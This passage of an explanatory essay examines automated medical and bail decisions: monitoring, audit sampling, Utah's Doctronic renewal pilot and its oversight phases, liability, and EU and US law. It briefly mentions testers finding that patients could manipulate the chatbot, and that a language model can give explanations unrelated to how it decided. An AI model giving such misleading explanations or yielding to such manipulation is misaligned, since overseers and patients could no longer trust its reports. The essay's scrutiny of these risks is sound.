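Dividing cases between people and the policy works better than using either alone because each handles the cases it is good at. Vaccaro and colleagues found some support for this idea. Combinations in which people and AI handled different parts of a task did better than other combinations. They call this result exploratory because those experiments may have differed in other ways too.

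Zhao argues that uncertainty should change what a system does, and that handing the case to a human is only one option. An insulin policy could request another glucose reading, or leave the dose unchanged until the next reading.

Ben-Michael and colleagues worked out a division of this kind for the bail court. They would follow the score only for kinds of defendant where it beat the judge even under the least favourable assumptions about unobserved outcomes. Only a small group met this test, those with high scores for missing court and reoffending and a warning flag for violence. Under those assumptions, following the score for this group would cut the rate of wrong decisions by only 0.4 percentage points, which suggests that people should sometimes keep nearly all the cases.

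The arrangement also fails if the policy is confident and wrong. The kidney model failed on every kidney, easy or difficult, because of the file format. A hospital therefore needs separate checks that the incoming data look like the data the policy learned from. The doctor should also decide a referred case before seeing what the policy would have done, or the doctor may repeat the policy's mistakes.

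### What must continue after release

A successful trial shows only that a policy worked with the patients, staff and software of that time. Zhao recommends tracking the policy's actions, the outcomes for each group of patients, the cases where staff overrule it and the quality of its data. Tracking actions gives the quickest warning. For example, staff can spot a 20% jump in the average insulin dose the morning after an update, without waiting for patients to fall ill.

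There is little evidence on how well hospitals monitor AI in live use. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) searched four databases for studies of medical AI after development and found 18 that qualified. Few of them monitored systems in live use, and those that did were mostly in radiology and in rich countries. Monitoring was more useful where staff had an agreed way to act on the results.

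Once doctors stop deciding the clear cases, someone has to check a random sample of them, because complaints and visible disasters reveal only some of the errors. The size of the sample determines how much harm can go unnoticed. Suppose a hospital automates 10,000 decisions a month and the error rate doubles from 1% to 2%. Auditors need to check about 800 cases to have a good chance of noticing. If they check 2% of decisions, reaching 800 takes four months, and the policy makes about 400 extra errors in that time. If they check 10%, it takes less than a month, and the policy makes about 80 extra errors. The sample should include more patients from small groups, where the policy could be failing with little effect on the overall error rate.

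The hospital should also decide before release what will make it withdraw the policy. Otherwise the managers who made the savings will be the ones judging whether five bad outcomes were just bad luck. A ward that normally has one severe low a month could suspend the policy at four in a month or at five:

| Suspend at | Chance of a false alarm in a year | Chance of catching a fourfold rise in its first month |
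| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 severe lows | 21% | 57% |
| 5 severe lows | 4% | 37% |

Neither is obviously right. A ward whose doctors can take over easily should probably accept more false alarms.

### Keeping people able to take over

A hospital can withdraw the policy only if someone can take over its decisions. If a doctor needs three minutes to set a dose, 10,000 doses a month is 500 hours of work, or about three full-time doctors. A hospital that has cut those posts can't follow its withdrawal rule, so at least some of the expected savings have to pay for keeping doctors available.

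The doctors also need to have kept their skill. Vaccaro and colleagues say their results don't establish how collaboration with AI affects learning or skill retention over time, because they pooled experimental data on task performance. The experiments therefore give a hospital no figure for how fast unused skill fades or how much practice would preserve it.

Passing only uncertain cases to doctors could make the problem worse, because they would rarely see ordinary patients. In the example above, doctors made errors in 6% of the uncertain cases. If lack of practice raised that rate to 14%, the shared arrangement would produce 36 errors, as many as when doctors decided everything.

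Giving doctors a random share of the clear cases would keep them in practice but put patients at greater risk. In the example, doctors get 3% of clear cases wrong and the policy gets 1% wrong, so 500 practice decisions a month would cause about ten extra errors. A safer method is for doctors to write down the dose they would give, without seeing the policy's, while the policy's dose takes effect. If the two doses are far apart, a second doctor reviews the case before the patient is treated. This gives the hospital an ongoing measure of its doctors' skill and keeps the record of intended doses that full replacement would otherwise end. It doesn't show how those doctors would cope with a whole ward at an hour's notice, which is a reason to occasionally switch the policy off for a day, with full staffing, to find out.

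## Legal authority and accountability

A hospital could run all these trials, keep its doctors in practice and still have no right to let the policy decide. The law gives the power to prescribe, like the power to jail, to particular people. A medical student may sometimes choose a better drug than a tired senior doctor, but a pharmacist won't fill a prescription that only the student has signed. A learned policy also lacks the authority to decide, however well it performs, until someone with the power to authorise it does so.

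### Information, validity and authority

*The Last Human Gate* (Canale, 2026) sets out three conditions for handing a decision to software. The paper is about company reviews, such as the security check a project must pass before launch, but the conditions apply just as well to prescriptions. *Information* means the system can obtain the facts the decision depends on, or is allowed to ask for them or decline to decide. *Validity* means its decisions are good enough across all the cases it will face, including the awkward ones. *Authority* means a valid mandate permits it to act.

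Trials and past records mostly provide evidence about validity, and validity can't make up for a lack of information or authority. Canale counts an approval as a failure if it exceeds the reviewer's mandate, and notes that a model cannot recover a missing fact by generating a plausible answer.

The paper also tests three language models on 300 invented projects. The best model got about 95% of individual reviews right, but it got every review right for only 77% of projects. An ordinary program given the rules and facts in structured form got all 1,700 reviews right. Ordinary code is therefore safer than a language model for enforcing limits that can be written down exactly, such as a list of drugs that the system may never renew.

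### Utah's agreement with Doctronic

Utah has gone further than most places in giving software this kind of authority. Doctronic, a New York start-up, runs a chatbot that renews prescriptions for Utah residents with chronic conditions. Patients prove their identity and photograph their medicine's label. The system checks a national record of what pharmacies have dispensed, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in health. It either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician. It may not prescribe a new drug, change a dose or renew controlled substances. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, the pilot covers 190 common drugs, and the company charges $4 per renewal.

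Utah law reserves prescribing for licensed professionals, so Doctronic needed an exemption. In 2024 the state legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can temporarily waive rules if the agency that enforces them agrees. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms for Doctronic. The parties signed it in October 2025, despite the word "Draft" in the title.

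Under the agreement, the state's licensing division will not enforce the ban on unlicensed practice against these renewals. It also will not discipline a clinician whose only role in a renewal is as the named prescriber. The agreement relaxes some telehealth rules too, but federal law still applies and injured patients can still sue. The state can cancel at any time, for any reason. Utah has therefore given one company permission to do one task, with one list of drugs, for 12 months, and has not licensed AI to practise medicine.

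Doctronic's system uses language models. The company must tell patients that they are dealing with generative AI, and its proposal describes several AI agents working together, with a language model checking the conversations. Patients can describe symptoms in their own words, but they can also try to persuade the system to do something it shouldn't. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a progress page from about three months into the pilot, reports that outside testers found potential vulnerabilities to such manipulation. The Office thinks the safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely, and hard stops block controlled substances.

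### Whether a doctor still checks each renewal

In phase one, a physician approves every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. In phase two, which covers the next 1,000 patients, the system sends renewals straight to the pharmacy and physicians check them all afterwards. In phase three, physicians check 5–10% of renewals each month. Early coverage gave the impression that doctors had already left the process, which was the plan for later phases. Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm*, for example, described renewals "without human oversight".

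Sources differ on when phase one ends. The signed agreement sets the threshold at 250 patients, while Becker's Hospital Review reports 250 prescriptions in each class of drug. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* mostly explains the difference. The state changed the threshold from 250 prescriptions in total to 250 in each medication group, and a group can move to phase two only with the Office's approval.

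Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) reported in October that a physician still had to approve each renewal. Two accounts from November mention no change. Doctronic is therefore still decision support, and no evidence yet exists on how it performs alone. Its first term also ended in October, and according to the state's published answers, the Office still had to decide whether to extend it.

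Counting renewals by group is an improvement, because 250 renewals spread over 190 drugs would average little more than one per drug, but it still permits large gaps. The drug list puts aspirin in the same class as the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban. If the review groups follow those classes, the group containing these drugs could qualify mostly on aspirin renewals. By the rule of three, 250 renewals without a serious error are compatible with a true rate of up to 1.2%, or 1,200 serious errors per 100,000 renewals.

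### What the system can find out about a patient

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether Doctronic has enough information to decide. The dispensing record shows which drugs a patient collected, but it doesn't reliably show blood tests, new diagnoses or a hospital's decision to stop a drug. Suppose a patient's kidneys have deteriorated since her last prescription for metformin, a diabetes drug. The test result is in her doctor's files, but nobody has told her. She tells the chatbot that nothing has changed, and nothing in the dispensing record contradicts her, so Doctronic would miss the change, as would a more capable language model.

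The Office replies that health professionals renew many prescriptions with equally little information. Covering clinicians approve queues of requests with little individual review, and telehealth services renew drugs for patients they have never met. Utah pharmacists may give emergency refills without the prescriber's authorisation. The Office therefore recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their health records or take a free video appointment, without requiring either.

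The dispute is partly about what to compare Doctronic with. The Office has chosen some of the weakest versions of current practice, though the memo acknowledges that the comparison is incomplete. Emergency doctors and pharmacists usually see the patient in person, and missing records matter most in chronic disease, which is what Doctronic treats. An emergency refill is also a temporary measure. If a patient's own doctor would have looked up the kidney test, Doctronic should be compared with that doctor.

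The Office also relies on the drug list, which it describes as excluding drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. That description seems inconsistent with the list, which includes metformin, a drug the memo gives as an example of one for which kidney tests are relevant. The Office later proposed requiring blood tests for chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug, and for the blood thinners, along with screening questions about bleeding and visits to a physician. The state has since removed flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, and butalbital, a headache drug, from the list.

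### The evidence from 500 urgent care cases

Doctronic's main evidence when it applied was a study of 500 urgent care telehealth visits, whose authors included the company's two founders. The AI's treatment plan agreed with the clinician's in 99.2% of cases and its leading diagnosis in 81%.

Those figures imply that in at least 91 cases, the AI and the clinician disagreed about the most likely diagnosis but their treatment plans counted as matching. Two illnesses can have the same treatment, so this isn't necessarily a fault, but it makes matching treatment plans a lenient test. Where the diagnoses differed, expert reviewers thought the AI's was better 36.1% of the time.

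Urgent care also differs from renewing prescriptions. An urgent care clinician has to diagnose someone who has just become ill. For a renewal, the patient already has a diagnosis, and the danger is an unnoticed change that makes a familiar drug unsafe. Such changes are uncommon, so overall agreement, like overall accuracy in the pregnancy screening study, is a poor measure of how often the system catches them.

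Agreement with clinicians, like RL-DITR's comparison against experts, is not a health outcome. The Doctronic study doesn't show whether patients recovered, let alone whether people who renew their drugs through Doctronic end up healthier than those who go through a clinic.

### What the Utah reviews add

The pilot's own reviews are more relevant because they concern actual renewals. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases during the first five months. The reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations and asked for more information in the rest. A second physician reviewed the disputed cases. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two physicians found the renewal appropriate.

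For every 1,000 requests, that means 720 recommendations. The first physician questioned about 65 of them, and about 22 satisfied neither physician. Without prior review, all 720 would have gone to the pharmacy.

The 97% figure is biased in the system's favour because the second physician saw only the disputed cases, so the review could turn a disagreement into an agreement but never the reverse. If second physicians had also examined the 655 approvals, they would presumably have questioned some of them. The state's slides for the medical board, State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, provide better evidence for the system by reporting that reviewers agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with each other. The slides also describe the risks in the disputed cases as generally mild.

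The AI passed the other 28% of requests to a physician, and reviewers thought 31% of those referrals were too cautious. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can adjust the system to approve more. That would reduce needless referrals, but the existing reviews would then apply to an earlier version, and the system would be approving cases that nobody had tested it on.

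The sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, although the state has started an independent evaluation. About three months in, the Office had received no reports of serious safety incidents. It also had no robust evidence of benefit, because it planned to measure most outcomes later.

### The dispute with the medical board

The state and the company argue that making renewals easier will save lives. The Office's memo cites an estimate that about 125,000 Americans die each year because patients don't take their medicines as prescribed. Doctronic's Matt Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting the prescription. Even if both figures are right, they don't show how much of the problem a chatbot can solve. Pavelle's 30% includes people who can't afford their medicine, and a $4 renewal doesn't lower its price. Oskowitz has also called the system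 "infinitely safer than a human doctor", but none of the published evidence comes close to showing that.

The state's stronger argument is that it can find out by running a supervised pilot. The pilot covers a limited set of drugs and starts with full review by physicians, and its agreements are published. The state can stop the pilot if it goes badly.

Eleven members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot in a letter dated 20 April. They argued that every refill requires a clinical reassessment, and that patients who keep renewing without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. They also objected that they had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, told Straight Arrow News that a patient renewing a drug may mention a headache or rash, and a clinician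 then has to judge whether the drug caused it.

The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) points out that a physician was approving every renewal, that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and that the board's role is advisory.

The state had the better case on immediate safety, because suspending phase one would have protected few patients from anything a reviewing physician would miss. But the board's clinical objections apply mainly to phases two and three, and the state's reply doesn't address them. The board was right about procedure, since its members license the people whose work the system is meant to take over. According to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), the five specialists who oversaw the pilot in July included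 no doctors. The state seems to have accepted at least part of this, because it now has a joint working group with the board.

### Who answers for a mistake

Every renewal carries a physician's name. In phase one, that physician has approved the renewal, but in phase three, the physician may only have helped set the system's general rules and may never have heard of the patient. The state has promised not to discipline that physician for being named, which is fair but makes the signature mean much less than it normally does.

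An injured patient would have to seek compensation from the company. When the Office reviewed Doctronic's terms of service, it found a clause denying liability for medical malpractice and another limiting damages to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The Office proposed deleting the first clause and exempting renewals in the pilot from the second. In its published answers, the Office now says that companies may not broadly disclaim liability and must either carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or insure themselves.

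Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, told Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts have not decided whether to hold Doctronic to the same standard as a doctor, mostly because nobody has yet asked them to. Insurance helps only if the patient can first show that somebody was at fault.

### The open federal question

American states license doctors, while the FDA regulates medical devices, including some software. Doctronic's executives regard their system as part of the practice of medicine and therefore subject to state regulation. Some experts told ABC News that the system falls under the FDA's authority, and the executives would not say whether they had sought the agency's permission.

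The FDA has so far taken no action. In January it declined to comment, saying the issue was outside its remit, and Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that it has signalled no plan to intervene. Lowell Schiller, a former chief counsel of the agency, thinks it may keep deferring to the state, as it has with medical marijuana, or may eventually act. Utah cannot settle the matter because its waiver covers only state law.

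The case against FDA regulation of Doctronic gets weaker as clinicians review fewer of its renewals. In phase one, a clinician reviews each recommendation, so the system at least resembles decision support as the FDA defines it. In phase three, it would send most renewals to the pharmacy without clinician review.

### First prescriptions for acne

On 5 October 2026, Utah announced a pilot that lets software start a treatment. The software, an app from the New York company Nolla Health, examines photographs of a patient's face, scores the acne and chooses among eight creams and gels, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026). The pilot is open to adults with mild to moderate acne. In the first phase, doctors review each prescription before release, as with Doctronic. Nolla's pilot requires two physicians for this review, according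 to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026).

| Stage | Doctronic, renewals | Nolla, first acne prescriptions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doctors approve each prescription before release | First 250 in each medication group | First 100 patients |
| Doctors check every prescription afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 400 patients |
| Doctors check a monthly sample | 5–10% | At least 10% |

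Diagnosing a condition is harder than renewing a prescription, but a wrong acne cream usually does less damage than a wrong heart drug. Its most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. Nolla also has clearer conditions for moving to the next stage. Its prescriptions must agree with the reviewing physicians' decisions at least 95% of the time, and it must catch every patient the rules exclude, such as someone who is pregnant. Doctronic's signed agreement lists agreement with physicians as a benchmark but sets no figure, and its 91% agreement on first review would fall short of Nolla's threshold.

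An app can meet a requirement to miss nobody even if it often misses patients it should turn away. If only five of the first 100 patients should be turned away and the app catches all five, it could still be missing up to 45% of such patients. The check is much more informative if doctors deliberately submit test cases the app should refuse.

The state handled the medical board differently this time. Nolla met its members before approval, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews. John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, still objects. He says an AI practising medicine alone should have to meet the high standards that apply to humans, and he doubts that it can.

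### What the law requires elsewhere

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Decisions that use health data generally need explicit consent or a substantial public interest. A European version of Doctronic could therefore probably operate with its patients' consent, as long as patients could have a person reconsider its decisions.

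The reach of Article 22 of the GDPR depends largely on what counts as a decision based "solely" on automated processing. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a company producing credit scores was itself making automated decisions if lenders drew strongly on the scores. By the same reasoning, Article 22 might still apply to a hospital's automated dosing system even if a doctor clicks "approve" on every dose.

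The EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can understand their limits, override their outputs and stop them. It doesn't generally require a person to decide each case, so having trained staff review a sample of decisions might be enough. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, which include some in courts and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety law.

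Holland & Knight counts about 40 US states with laws on how providers may use AI in clinical care. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, which took effect in 2025, bars health insurers' software from denying, delaying or changing care as medically unnecessary. Only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may make that judgment. The legislature had an obvious reason to focus on refusals, since insurers save money by refusing care. Doctronic, by contrast, earns its fee from prescription renewals, and its most dangerous mistake is to approve one it should have refused.

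### Should a person decide even if the policy is better?

These laws protect something that a comparison of outcomes leaves out. Even if a policy has passed every test and makes fewer mistakes than the people it would replace, there are three serious arguments for having a human decide.

One argument for keeping human decision-makers is that somebody should be answerable. A doctor who prescribes carelessly can lose her licence, which gives her a reason to be careful and gives the patient someone to hold responsible, whereas software has no licence to lose. But human decision-makers are often less answerable than this suggests. American judges, for example, generally can't be sued for damages over their rulings. A company can also be made to pay for its system's mistakes, and it controls the system, unlike a physician who is named as responsible but never saw the case. This makes the company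 answerable only if it bears the cost of those mistakes, which it would not if damages were limited to $200.

Decision-makers also owe people reasons. A patient who is refused a drug should be able to learn why, if only to correct a mistake in her records. Yet a clinician working through a queue of refill requests may record no reason, and some bail judges have reacted to details that predict little. Doctronic has to log every decision point, which is more than most clinics could offer. But a log doesn't fully explain a decision, and a language model can write a convincing explanation that had nothing to do with its decision. People do this too, but a judge's stated reasons at least commit the judge to treating similar cases the same way.

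The last argument is that people must be able to contest a decision. This requires that someone with the power to change the decision will review it, but a human doesn't have to make the original decision. Human decisions often lack even this review. For example, a defendant whose bail hearing lasts a few minutes may spend weeks in jail before anyone reconsiders the decision.

A right to contest protects people only from mistakes they can see. A patient who is refused a prescription renewal will complain, but a patient whose drug has become unsafe for her won't know to object when it is renewed. Doctronic's patients can ask for a physician at any time, but this does little about wrongful approvals, and random checks by doctors protect those patients better. A right to contest works better for bail, because a defendant who is wrongly jailed knows it and has every reason to demand a hearing.

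Bail also differs because the defendant has no choice, whereas a patient can decline a $4 renewal and see a doctor instead. When a state locks someone up, there is a good case that an official whom the public can remove should take responsibility for it. But if the New York simulation is right and the policy is more accurate, requiring a judge to decide every case keeps many people in jail unnecessarily.

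A court could avoid much of this drawback by letting the policy release defendants but not jail them. Anyone it did not release would go before a judge, who would not be bound by its prediction. California's rule for insurers is similar, since it reserves refusals for clinicians. The court would still have to show that the automatic releases were safe, and judges might come to treat every defendant the policy sends them as dangerous. The arrangement also works poorly for prescriptions, where an approval can do as much harm as a refusal.
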